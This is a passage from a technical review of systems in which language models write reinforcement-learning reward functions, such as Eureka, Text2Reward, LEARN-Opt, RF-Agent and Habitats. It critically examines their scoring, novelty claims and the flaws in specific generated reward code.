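The 52% average improvement depends on how extreme scores are treated. When the expert reward is barely better than the fitness function, the score's denominator is tiny and the score becomes very large. One of the printed functions for opening a cabinet has a score of 11.98. Without a limit, a score like that on one of the 29 tasks would add 38 percentage points to the average improvement. Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which cuts that contribution to 7 points. The lower limit favours Eureka because it hides how much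 worse a generated reward performs than training on the fitness function alone.

The main result still holds. The search usually found reward code at least as good as the benchmark's own, even though it was given no template or worked example.

### What the reflection and the rounds contribute

Ma and colleagues removed the reflection by telling GPT-4 only how the fitness changed during training and nothing about the separate reward terms. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and by more for robots with many joints. This comparison averages over the five searches instead of taking the best one, so it more fairly shows what a single search gains from the reflection.

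Ma and colleagues also tested whether generating more first drafts would work as well as revising in rounds. The best reward from 32 first drafts performed worse on both groups of tasks than the best from two rounds of 16. They conclude that the evolutionary search is indispensable, but the test supports a narrower claim, because a full search produces 80 functions and they did not compare it with 80 first drafts.

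Revision can also start from a person's code. In experiments that replaced GPT-4's first attempt with the expert reward, the result beat both the expert reward and ordinary Eureka on every task tested. The Kettle task shows how much a small edit can matter. The robot should hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. The expert reward penalised the distance from each hand to its handle. Once both hands were close, it also added 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance in metres from spout to bucket. At 0.4 metres this term is −0.3, so a robot that reached both handles with the spout that far from the bucket lost reward for doing so.

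The reflection showed almost no successes and a spout term that stayed near zero. GPT-4 changed the term to 5(1 − 2d), which is +1 at 0.4 metres, and rescaled the penalties for the hands. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. GPT-4's comments mention only that the term was small, but much of the gain probably came from the term no longer being negative at the wrong moment.

### Corrections from people

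A person watching a video can notice things that a list of numbers leaves out, so Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, has a user watch rollouts after each training run and describe in ordinary language what went wrong. The model then gets these comments along with its previous code.

The main test was Stack Cube, in which a robot arm must put cube A on cube B and let go. The instruction included the release, and the first draft of the reward function accounted for it by giving 5 points per step when cube A was in place, still and free of the gripper. The trained robot put the cube in the right place but did not let go.

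The scoring helps explain why. Holding the cube in position earned about 3 points per step: one for having the gripper at the cube, one for the grasp and one for the cube's position. Letting go cleanly earned 5, but if the cube was still moving, the reward dropped to about 1 until the cube settled. No term rewarded the robot for starting to open its gripper.

The user wrote, "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B." In the revised code, holding the cube still in place earned about 5 points and releasing it earned 10, so the advantage of releasing it rose from 2 points to 5. The new robot sometimes succeeded. The user then asked for a denser reward to make it more reliable, and the model added terms for how far the gripper was open, for keeping hold of the cube on the way, and for moving an empty gripper towards the stacking position. The last term is odd because an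 empty gripper should move towards cube A.

Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to about one when the first draft was few-shot code. The gain was smaller with zero-shot code, which was worse to begin with. Each curve averages only three generated reward functions. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, though they looked only at the videos and learning curves, not the code. They did not test how often a fresh draft would succeed without comments, so some of the gain could come from having more attempts.

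Ma and colleagues tried using human comments to revise the Humanoid's reward function, generating only one version per round. The first robot moved in forward squat jumps. After a comment asking for running, it alternated its legs but kept its torso so low that the user called it a duck walk. The next version hopped on one foot. When GPT-4 revised the code to fix the hopping, it also deleted the penalty for a low torso that it had added a round earlier, and the user had to ask for it back. Most people who later compared videos preferred the resulting runner to the fastest one from the automatic search, but this method required someone to watch every version and remember what earlier versions had got right.

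### Who supplies the fitness function?

The automatic search doesn't need a human observer, but it does need a fitness function, which Eureka uses to choose the best candidate in each round, report progress in the reflection and measure the final result. Benchmark tasks come with a fitness function, but a new request, such as making an Ant wave its leg, does not, and writing a measure of waving is about as hard as writing a reward for it.

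Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, tried to have the model supply the measure as well. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and a one-line objective. It trains a policy on each of eight reward functions and records the robot's states and actions in a table. The model then builds the judges:

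1. It reasons in words about what good behaviour would look like for this objective.
2. It proposes a measurement that can be calculated from the recorded table.
3. It writes one program to compute the measurement and another to rank the candidates by it.

The model does this three times, producing three pairs of programs. Each pair selects one reward function, and the function selected by a majority of the pairs wins. The same programs evaluate the candidates in every later round. The model receives the winning function's code and measurements when it writes the next eight candidates.

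Cardenoso and Caarls ran the whole process ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They then trained new policies on each final reward function with four seeds not used in the search, and scored the policies with measures they had written themselves. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt that used these hand-written measures during the search. In the table, lower numbers are better for the first two tasks and higher numbers are better for the rest.

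| Task and measure | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average run | Average run with human measures | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error × 1,000 | 4.80 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from goal | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

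LEARN-Opt's average run was worse than the original reward on every task. With human measures, results were much better on the Ant and the quadcopter, about the same on the Humanoid and the cabinet, and worse on Cartpole. The best of the ten runs beat the original reward on four tasks, though the differences for the quadcopter and the cabinet are small compared with the variation between seeds. Cardenoso and Caarls also ran Eureka with human measures. Its average run was worse than the original reward on all five tasks, and its best runs were roughly level with LEARN-Opt's.

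The model's own measures were good enough to perform about as well as Eureka. But the favourable results, in the last column, come from the best of the ten runs, which Cardenoso and Caarls picked using their human measures. A user without such a measure could not have picked that run and should expect a result closer to the average. The model's judges could perhaps have voted across the ten runs too, but Cardenoso and Caarls do not report trying this.

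The tasks were also easy to measure. "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" specifies speed as the measure. With "wave its leg", the model would have to decide whether to measure speed, distance or height, which is where Text2Reward's function for the Ant was weakest. If the model misreads "wave" when writing the reward, it may also misread it when writing the judge, and a vote among three programs by the same model would not correct a shared mistake. For unusual behaviours, LEARN-Opt therefore leaves a person to check a measure instead of writing one. That could still save effort, since a person can read a short program or compare its ranking with a few videos.

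### Wider searches

Other systems keep the human fitness function but change how the search uses it. Cardenoso and Caarls describe an early example, CARD (2024), in which one component writes the reward code and another analyses the robot's trajectories to suggest improvements. This gives the model evidence about what the robot did, as well as the totals for each reward term.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, changed what the search remembers. Their system stores every reward function in a tree, with its training results and a short explanation of its design. To decide which function to develop next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Starting at the root, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

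(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ(√(2 log(N_parent + 1)/N) + v)

Q reflects the best fitness found on that branch, N is the number of visits to it, and v is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward function is. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on. Leaving out v, suppose a parent has had 10 visits, branch A has a scaled fitness of 0.8 and 8 visits, and branch B has 0.5 and 2 visits. With λ at 0.5, A scores 1.19 and B scores 1.27, so the search tries B, the less explored branch. With λ at 0.1, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.65, so the search returns to A, which has the higher fitness.

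RF-Agent also varies what it asks the model to do. It may ask the model to change the current function's structure or weights, combine it with terms from other successful functions, learn from the whole path of functions that led to it, or write something unlike what the tree already contains. Eureka's prompt doesn't include most of this history.

Gao and colleagues compared the two systems on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 reward functions each. The first row below gives the average normalised scores they reported. The second gives the averages recalculated from their rounded scores without the cabinet task.

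| Average normalised score | Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka, GPT-4o | RF-Agent, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven tasks | 0.63 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| Without the cabinet | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.34 |

On the cabinet task, training on the fitness function scored 0.04 and training on the expert reward scored 0.11. The gap of 0.07 is no larger than the variation between seeds, yet it is the denominator used to normalise every other score on the task. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent's score of 0.79 therefore becomes nearly 11 and Eureka's 0.52 becomes nearly 7. Gao and colleagues did not cap the normalised scores, as Ma and colleagues had. If the cabinet task is excluded, the tree search still has a clear advantage with the weaker model, but its advantage with GPT-4o shrinks from 0.68 to about 0.14.

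The results on two-handed tasks also favour RF-Agent with a weak model. RF-Agent used GPT-4o-mini and 512 reward functions per task, and it matched or slightly beat the expert rewards on the tasks where those rewards work well. On three of these tasks, including stacking blocks and opening a bottle, Eureka reached less than half the expert's success rate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not reduce the number of training runs.

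*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) describes a system that revises the individual terms of a reward function. The language model writes several versions of each term, and the system measures how similar they are in text and in meaning, using a neural network that reads code to represent the meaning. Each term's uncertainty score is 1 minus the higher of the two similarities, and the model rewrites the terms with high scores. The system then tunes the numbers inside each term with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try.

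Mo reports an average normalised score of 5.62 on nine Isaac Gym tasks, against 2.66 for Eureka and 2.78 for Text2Reward. On the 20 two-handed tasks, the success rate was 65.63%, against 55.30% for Eureka and 56.87% for Text2Reward. The averages come without error bars. Experiments that isolate the method's parts leave most of the Isaac Gym gain unexplained. Tuning the terms separately improved the Isaac Gym score by 12.4% over tuning them together, which implies that the simpler version already scored about 5.0, nearly twice Eureka's score. The reported benefit of the uncertainty score was faster training, with 20% fewer iterations needed to reach the same performance.

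The uncertainty score measures whether the model's versions of a term agree, so a term will look certain if the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might with a penalty that has the wrong shape. The tuning step also needs a measure of performance for each term, whereas Eureka needs only one for the whole task. For a leg-waving Ant, someone would have to define what counts as a good wave and how still the other legs and the torso should be.

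## Three meanings of "novel"

Xie and colleagues call their locomotion behaviours novel, and Ma and colleagues call Eureka's rewards novel, but they mean different things. Researchers use the word for three separate claims:

- A task is novel if the benchmark has no expert reward for it.
- A reward is novel if its values differ from those of the expert reward.
- A behaviour is novel if the agent moves in a way that nobody described, or that earlier policies did not show.

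The definition of a novel behaviour contains two conditions, and a behaviour can meet one without meeting the other. For example, a movement can surprise the person who wrote the prompt even if other simulated robots have moved that way for years.

### One case of each

The Hopper's back flip is a novel task because the simulator has no built-in reward for flipping. It is not a novel behaviour, because the instruction specified a back flip. We can't tell whether the reward is novel, because there is no expert reward to compare it with. So nobody can show that a result is novel both as a task and as a reward.

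Whether a task is novel depends on what a benchmark happens to include. Two of the six tasks that Xie and colleagues list, moving the Hopper and the Ant forward, are not novel in this sense, because the standard rewards for both robots already favour forward speed. Pen spinning with a simulated hand is novel, but Ma and colleagues fixed the sequence of pen positions in advance.

The clearest case of a novel reward is one that Eureka wrote for the Shadow Hand, a simulated five-fingered hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. This standard task already has an expert-written reward, and Eureka's reward tended to be high where the expert's was low. Ma and colleagues did not compare how the hand moved under the two rewards, so there is no evidence that the behaviour was also novel.

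A novel behaviour need not be a good one. The Humanoid's forward squat jump, for example, was something nobody had asked for. The task was standard, and the reward was a conventional mix of forward speed and penalties for effort, extreme joint positions and falling. Ma and colleagues did not measure this reward's correlation with the expert reward or check whether earlier policies had moved this way.

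### How Eureka's rewards compare with human ones

Two programs can look different and compute the same thing, so Ma and colleagues compared the programs' outputs. They collected every transition (a state, an action and the next state) from a training run that used a Eureka reward. They scored each transition with both the Eureka reward and the expert reward, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

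They did this for the nine Isaac Gym tasks and plotted each reward's correlation against its human normalised score. Most of the rewards correlated weakly with the human expert's reward and outperformed it. The correlation tended to be lower on tasks with more variables to control. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from the best possible on hard tasks, which leaves more room to be both different and better. A few rewards had negative correlations and still performed much better than the human ones, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition.

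They print two of the negative cases, and neither supports that reading well. The reward for opening a cabinet drawer has a correlation of −0.30. It sums terms for bringing the gripper to the handle, closing the fingers around it and opening the drawer, the terms most people would choose. The scale of the drawer term is unusual. It is e^(20x), where x is the opening in metres, so it grows from 1 when the drawer is shut to about 2,440 at 0.39 metres, where the fitness function counts a success.

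Stretching a scale like this lowers the correlation without changing which of two drawer positions gets the higher reward. With positions spread evenly over that range, x and e^(20x) have a correlation of about 0.76. The stretch alone can't make a correlation negative, so the negative sign must come from the other terms or from the particular transitions in that run.

The Shadow Hand's reward has a correlation of −0.26 and a normalised score of 1.45, and it contains what looks like a mistake. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion. Multiplying the corresponding numbers in two quaternions and adding the products gives q, which is 1 or −1 when the orientations match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. GPT-4's code uses the smaller of q and 1 − q as a distance m, and calculates the rotation term as e^(−m/2).

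| Object's orientation | q | Rotation term |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the goal | 1 | 1.00 |
| A third of a turn away | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Half a turn away | 0 | 1.00 |
| A third of a turn away | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| Matches the goal | −1 | 1.65 |

An object in the right orientation can therefore get the same score as one that is half a turn away. The term is a sensible guide only when q is negative. The policy may have succeeded despite the error by learning to push q towards −1, which does bring the object to the goal. An error of this kind is more likely than a new design principle to have produced the odd correlation.

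A reward can be correct and have a negative correlation without producing new movement. Suppose a robot hand starts 10 centimetres from a button and reaches it in four steps, slowing down as it gets close. One reward gives 1 when the hand presses the button, and the other gives 1 for each centimetre of progress towards it.

| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For pressing the button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
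| For progress towards it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation over these steps is −0.77, yet both rewards favour a hand that goes to the button and presses it. The potential-based shaping described by Ng and colleagues also changes the reward at every step without changing the best policy. Conversely, two rewards that agree closely on most steps can lead to different movement if a small difference adds up over a long run. Showing that a behaviour is new therefore requires comparing the movements themselves.

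### Invention or recall?

The case that a language model produces something new, and does not just repeat what it has read, can be set out in steps:

1. A person asks for a behaviour that has no expert reward.
2. The model writes a reward function without having a solution to copy.
3. Training on that function produces a policy that performs the behaviour.
4. The model must therefore have worked out the solution itself.

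The prompt contained no reward for a backflip, but GPT-4's training data may well have. The instruction names the movement, and researchers have discussed backflips by simulated robots since 2017, so GPT-4 could have been recalling a description of how to reward one, or even the code.

Ma and colleagues respond to a similar worry about Eureka by noting that GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 and that both of Eureka's benchmarks came out at about that time or later. The training data is therefore unlikely to have included much about those tasks. This is a reasonable argument that GPT-4 had not memorised the benchmarks' reward code, though it is weaker for Isaac Gym, whose paper appeared in August 2021, than for the two-handed tasks, whose paper followed in 2022.

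The dates reveal little about GPT-4's more general knowledge of the tasks. Ma and colleagues note that researchers had widely used many of the Isaac Gym tasks, even if GPT-4 had not seen these versions, so they ran the correlation test. Their reward function for the squat jump takes 16 inputs, and 12 of them, including `death_cost` and `termination_height`, do not appear in the observation code they print for the Humanoid. The prompt for that experiment may have supplied the names, or the model may have memorized them from the benchmark.

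The reply also does not apply to Text2Reward's back flip, because the MuJoCo Hopper was in common use years before 2021. It does not apply to experiments with newer models either, because their training data may include the reward functions printed in the Eureka and Text2Reward papers.

A model that has read about backflips can recall the idea, but it must still write a program that expresses a backflip in a particular simulator's variables. That work is useful to someone who just wants a robot that flips, wherever the idea came from. The idea's origin matters for the stronger claim that language models can find behaviours nobody has thought of. Testing that claim requires a behaviour that the prompt doesn't name.

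### Behaviours that no one names

Researchers were looking for unnamed behaviours before language models wrote rewards. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that give a policy a random label at the start of each run. A second network, the decoder, predicts the label from what the robot did. The policy's reward is the logarithm of the probability the decoder gave the right label. A probability of 0.5 gives −0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives −0.11, so the policy gets a higher reward by moving in a recognisably different way for each label.

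This produced gaits with a range of speeds and directions on the Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and on the Ant. A simulated hand learned to point and to bring its thumb and forefinger together, but also to hold poses that would hurt a person. The methods did badly on a humanoid called Toddler, which after 15,000 training iterations had learned only 40 distinguishable behaviours, all very unnatural. Achiam and colleagues argue that the movements people consider natural are a tiny share of all possible movements, and that a reward for being distinguishable does not favour them.

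They also tried replacing the decoder with random rewards. Each label c had its own reward function,

R(s, a, c) = v_c · s

where s is the list of numbers describing the robot's state and v_c is a random list of weights of the same length, scaled so that its overall size is 1. One label might reward a mixture of high torso, bent knee and backward speed, in random proportions.

With 64 labels, the Cheetah learned little more than two kinds of behaviour in each training run, running forward and running backward. The Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, barely moved. No label made the Ant behave consistently from one rollout to the next. Training with one random reward at a time gave no better results, so learning many behaviours at once was not the main problem.

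This suggests that a training algorithm will not turn just any reward into interesting movement. The evidence is limited because the experiment tested only weighted sums of the state. Achiam and colleagues say another kind of random reward might do better.

### Letting a language model choose the objectives

A language model encodes a lot of information about which movements people find meaningful, so it could generate objectives that are neither random nor chosen by a person. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) tested this idea in *Habitats*. Their system keeps a population of reward functions, each paired with a policy trained on it. In every generation, it scores every policy under every reward. A pair survives only if its policy scores at least as well on its own reward as any other policy in the population, and better than random actions.

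A language model called the Planner then takes the survivors and all the scores as input. It sets the number of new rewards, chooses up to three parents for each, and writes a short instruction. A second model, the Mutator, turns the instruction into code. Nobody supplies a target behaviour or a fitness function.

The scores also provide a measure of how different the policies are. The system first rescales the scores under each reward to run from 0 to 1. Here is an invented population of three:

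| Policy | Reward for running forward | Reward for running backward | Reward for jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward runner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backward runner | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jumper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

*Behavioural diversity* is the average cosine distance between rows, which is 0 for rows with the same proportions and 1 for rows with nothing in common. The distance between the two runners is 1 and each is 0.59 from the jumper, so the diversity is 0.73. Unlike Eureka's correlation, this measure depends on what the policies do, so a rewritten reward that leads to the same movement adds no diversity.

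Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions. Independent Generation writes each new reward without using parent rewards. Direct Mutation gives the surviving rewards to the Mutator without a Planner. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash and ran in four environments. One was a card table with no built-in goal, where a tabular agent stored a separate value for each action in each of 6,561 states. PPO trained the policies in the other three, which were the Hopper, the Cheetah and Cart-Pole (a cart with a hinged pole). The table gives the mean diversity of the final population over three runs, with the standard deviation.

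| Environment | Independent Generation | Direct Mutation | Habitats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 0.38 ± 0.18 | 0.39 ± 0.27 | 0.67 ± 0.20 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.17 ± 0.16 | 0.29 ± 0.19 | 0.45 ± 0.02 |
| Hopper | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.12 |
| Cheetah | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.15 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |

Habitats came first in every environment, but there were only three runs and some of the ranges overlap. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are not on a common scale, because each method is measured against the rewards it generated.

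Diverse policies are not necessarily skilled, and the main measure of skill is easy to misread. *Specialist quality* is a policy's rescaled score on its own reward, so a value of 1 means only that the policy was the best in its population. Direct Mutation scored 1.00 on the Hopper, even though it averaged roughly zero distinct policies that clearly beat random actions. The robot policies had trained for only 100,000 steps each, or about 100 full episodes. In longer experiments, with 10 or 50 million steps per policy, Habitats still had the highest diversity.

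A fairer comparison used ten card tasks fixed in advance, such as sorting cards or collecting three of a kind. For each method, a new controller learned to switch between 15 of the evolved policies. After 10,000 episodes, the Habitats controller had a win rate of 62% against policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes, counting a tie as half a win. The rate was 53% for Direct Mutation and 47% for Independent Generation. Habitats tied on five of the ten tasks, and the comparison doesn't count the computation used to evolve the policies.

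The card runs also show that reward code and behaviour are only loosely connected. A policy trained on an objective called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* scored highest on four other rewards, beating the specialist trained on each. Those four rewards differed in both code and meaning, and one of them was for putting cards in ascending order.

The behaviour that Bolouri and colleagues feature most prominently, a Cheetah galloping backward, is a weak example of novelty. The prompt's description of the Cheetah lists running backward among its sample objectives, and random rewards had already made a Cheetah run backward in 2018.

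*The Downward Stroller*, from Cart-Pole, is a better example. The prompt suggests balancing the pole, swinging it, or moving the cart to a target. This reward instead favours letting the pole hang straight down while the cart moves at a moderate speed and stays away from the ends of the track. Ordinary Cart-Pole rewards treat a hanging pole as a failure. A language model, not a person, proposed this combination and described it before training began. The model seems less likely to have simply recalled this behaviour than the back flip, although Bolouri and colleagues do not report checking whether earlier policies had done the same.

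## Behaviours produced in simulation

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on six locomotion tasks, three for the Hopper, including a back flip, and three for the Ant. Each instruction was one short sentence, such as "Control the Ant to lie down." GPT-4 wrote the reward functions without worked examples. The researchers trained policies on these functions with PPO, then watched 100 rollouts per task and agreed on how many had succeeded.

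| Robot | Task | Successes in 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Move forward | 100 |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99 |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100 |
| Ant | Move forward | 94 |
| Ant | Lie down | 98 |
| Ant | Wave a leg | 95 |

The abstract puts the success rate at over 94%, but the lowest score is exactly 94%.

The trained robots evidently did something acceptable nearly every time, partly because all 100 rollouts begin from almost the same pose. According to the documentation of Gym, the library that supplied the simulated robots, the Hopper starts upright with its leg straight, and random noise shifts its position and joints by at most 0.005 metres or radians. Xie and colleagues do not say how many reward functions or training seeds each score is based on.

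They also report no forward speeds, although the simulator calculates them at every step, and they did not train policies on the standard forward reward for comparison. Atasever and colleagues' 2026 test of Text2Reward on a quadruped did measure speed.

For the four tasks other than moving forward, Xie and colleagues print the reward code. The function for lying down is the simplest:

R = −z − 0.1‖v‖² − 0.01‖a‖²

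z is the height of the Ant's torso, v is the torso's velocity and a is the list of motor torques. Sinking from 0.75 to 0.35 metres adds 0.4 to the reward at every step, and lying still with the motors off avoids both penalties. Lying low and still is close to what most people would mean by the request, although the function ignores which way up the Ant is. The leg-waving function measures the speed of the right joints, which is also related to the request. The back flip function is much less closely related to its request.

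### The Back Flip function

At every step, the printed function adds up four terms:

- the speed of the foot joint in either direction, in radians per second;
- −100 if the torso is lower than 1.25 metres, or if the angle of the thigh joint or the leg joint (the knee) is below zero;
- −50 if the torso's horizontal speed is below 0.1 metres per second or the foot joint's speed is below 0.1 radians per second;
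- the torso's forward velocity, multiplied by ten when it is negative.

None of these terms measures whole-body rotation or distinguishes a back flip from a front flip. In its comment on the first term, GPT-4 wrote that rotation around the foot joint means a flip is happening. But that joint is the ankle, which the Hopper's model file limits to 45 degrees each way. The ankle can move back and forth quickly within that range, but it can't turn the body through a full circle.

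According to another comment, the −100 is for touching the ground with something other than the foot, but the conditions don't detect that. In the model file, the thigh and knee joints can move between −150 and 0 degrees, where 0 is a straight leg. Any bend therefore makes an angle negative and triggers the penalty, whether or not the robot has fallen.

The height threshold is almost as strict. The torso starts at 1.25 metres, with the sole of the foot about four centimetres above the floor. After the robot drops onto a flat foot, its torso is at about 1.21 metres even with the leg straight, so it must keep its leg straight while in the air or on its toe to avoid the penalty.

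The velocity term penalises the most natural kind of back flip. A robot that springs backward at 1 metre per second loses 10 points of reward per step. GPT-4 may have made a sign error in a term meant to favour backward motion, because backward velocity is negative and multiplying it by ten makes it more negative.

The next table applies the function to single steps of invented movements. The foot joint turns at 5 radians per second in every row except the last.

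| Movement during the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stiff-legged hop, torso above 1.25 m, forward at 1 m/s | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Ordinary hop with a bent leg, forward at 1 m/s | 5 − 100 + 1 = −94 |
| Front flip with a bent leg, forward at 1 m/s | 5 − 100 + 1 = −94 |
| Back flip with a bent leg, forward at 1 m/s | 5 − 100 + 1 = −94 |
| Back flip with a bent leg, backward at 1 m/s | 5 − 100 − 10 = −105 |
| Standing still with a bent leg | −100 − 50 = −150 |

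A flip in either direction earns the same reward as an ordinary hop. If the robot's leg is nearly always bent, the penalty is close to a constant −100, and a constant penalty doesn't change which policy is best when runs have a fixed length. The rest of the reward is for flapping the ankle and moving forward.

A policy that learned the stiff-legged hop would have a strong incentive not to flip. Halfway through a flip, the torso hangs below the leg, so the robot would have to jump very high to keep its torso above 1.25 metres.

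### The Front Flip function

When the instruction was to "front flip in the forward direction", GPT-4 wrote a much more suitable function that includes the torso's own rotation. At each step, it adds the torso's angular velocity if positive, which for the Hopper means tipping forward, and subtracts 0.1 times the gap between the torso's angle and 2π, a full turn. The other terms reward forward speed, a torso height near 0.5 metres, and negative velocities of the knee and foot joints.

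A rough calculation shows that the rotation term dominates. The sum of angular velocity over the steps is the total angle turned divided by the step length, 0.008 seconds. One full forward turn therefore adds 2π/0.008, or about 785, to the total reward, however fast the robot makes it. Xie and colleagues trained these robots in runs of 200 steps, or 1.6 seconds, so moving forward at 1 metre per second for a whole run adds only 200.

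The function ignores backward rotation, so a robot that rocks forward and back collects reward on every forward swing. The potential-based shaping described by Ng and colleagues would cancel the gains from this loophole. About 13 forward swings of half a radian earn as much reward as a full turn, but a robot could hardly fit those swings and their returns into 1.6 seconds, so a flip is probably still the better choice if training finds it. Rocking would be a stronger alternative in a longer run.

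The same model wrote two reward functions for the same robot, one that measures a flip and one that does not. The first scored 99% and the second scored 100%.

### Why the Hopper may have flipped anyway

The environment's rules for ending a run make the result harder to explain. Xie and colleagues state that they used the default settings for all tasks. According to the Farama Foundation, a Hopper run ends by default when the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, so the run would end before the robot could complete a flip.

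With the rule in force, the Back Flip function would also make falling over quickly the best policy, unless training discovered the stiff-legged hop. An ordinary hop scores −94 per step, or −18,800 over 200 steps. A robot that stands still and topples after 50 steps scores only −7,500, because the penalties stop when the run ends.

Xie and colleagues therefore most likely switched the rule off for the flips, which would make their remark about default settings too general. Without the rule, a robot that overbalances can keep going. Kicking the foot and driving forward might turn it over, and a robot that tumbles repeatedly could earn a high reward for both ankle speed and forward speed. In that case, the flip was a by-product of the reward. But tumbling forward would more naturally produce front flips, and the score is for back flips.

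Other explanations are possible. The appendix heading calls the printed code a "sample", so the policy may have been trained on a different function. The Python classes for the Hopper could also define a bent knee as a positive angle, which would make the penalty less severe but would not supply the missing measure of rotation. The people watching the videos may also have accepted movements that were only roughly back flips.

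The published materials don't settle whether the robot did a back flip. The Text2Reward project page shows the behaviours in videos but gives no measurements of rotation. The code repository that Xie and colleagues released lists scripts for ManiSkill2 and MetaWorld, but none for the Hopper or the Ant. A log of the torso's angle would be enough, since a back flip should rotate the torso one full turn backward. Without one, the 100% score is fair evidence that the robot did something that looked like a back flip, but poor evidence that GPT-4's code specified one.

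### A flip on a real one-legged robot

In experiments with hand-written rewards, the behaviour learned depended heavily on which rotation the reward function measured. In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught a one-legged robot to do a front flip. The robot weighs 12.45 kilograms, stands 89 centimetres tall, and has a thigh, a calf and a flat foot, with no separate torso.

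They divided the two-second movement into take-off, flight and landing, and trained three policies that differed only in the reward used during flight. The first reward was the rotation speed of the thigh, the robot's main body, and the second was the angular momentum of the whole robot. The third was the rotation speed of the whole robot, calculated as its angular momentum divided by its moment of inertia. Moment of inertia is the robot's resistance to being spun, and it is larger when the mass is spread out.

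| Reward in the flight phase | Angular momentum reached (kg·m²/s) | Whole-body rotation speed reached (rad/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thigh rotation speed | – | – | No take-off, no net rotation |
| Whole-body angular momentum | 4.3 | 4.8 | Took off, incomplete flip |
| Whole-body rotation speed | 6.0 | 10.6 | Full flip |

The first policy rapidly bent and straightened its knee. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the calf turned the other way and the two movements cancelled. The second policy kept its leg extended because nothing in the reward favoured folding it. The third folded its knee in the air, and its rotation sped up from 7.4 to 10.6 radians per second. Angular momentum stays constant in flight, so the fold must have cut the moment of inertia by about 30%.

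The policy rewarded for momentum also ended up with less momentum than the one rewarded for rotation speed. Training had evidently not found the best policy for the momentum reward, so the comparison shows the behaviour PPO produced with each reward more than the behaviour that would maximise it.

The first result is the most relevant to Text2Reward because GPT-4's Back Flip function also rewards fast movement at one joint, which a robot can produce without turning over. Its Front Flip function rewards the rotation of a single body part, though an extra term for reaching a full turn gives some protection against this failure. The Hopper has a different body from Kang and colleagues' robot, so that robot's failure does not prove that Xie and colleagues' policies failed in the same way.

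Kang and colleagues then had the real robot perform the full flip. This required knowledge that a sentence such as "do a front flip" does not contain. A motor can produce less torque as it spins faster. A policy trained without this limit flipped in an unrestricted simulation but landed too early once the simulator enforced the limit. Early tests on the hardware also broke a gear, so the team added a penalty for the load on the transmission and ended a training run with 50% probability whenever the load passed a critical level.

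### Skills from preset terms

Language to Rewards, in which the model fills in targets for preset reward terms, produced a wider range of movements than Text2Reward's six. Its nine quadruped tasks included sitting, rolling onto its back, spinning, and spinning with two diagonally opposite paws in the air. Its eight tasks for a simulated arm and hand included flipping an object over and lifting two objects at once.

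Yu and colleagues wrote down the expected result for each task. The following four are examples.

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Early in the morning, head towards the sun | The robot faces east |
| Roll by 180 degrees | The robot's belly faces up |
| Lift an object to 0.5 metres | The object stays above 0.4 metres for one second |
| Turn on the faucet | The valve turns 90 degrees |

These criteria make the results easier to interpret than those for the Hopper's flips. They also show that a behaviour without an expert reward can still have a simple numerical test. The sunrise task separates understanding the instruction from producing the movement, because the model had to work out that the sun rises in the east, but the movement was an ordinary turn.

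Language to Rewards had a clearly higher success rate on 11 of the 17 tasks than both the system with ready-made skills and the version without a written motion description. On the other six, it performed about as well as they did. The ready-made skills worked for touching an object but not for movements outside their list.

Yu and colleagues also used conversation to make the quadruped stand on its hind legs and moonwalk. They gave four instructions and watched the result after each one. The moonwalk was a demonstration outside the 17 scored tasks, so it has no success rate.

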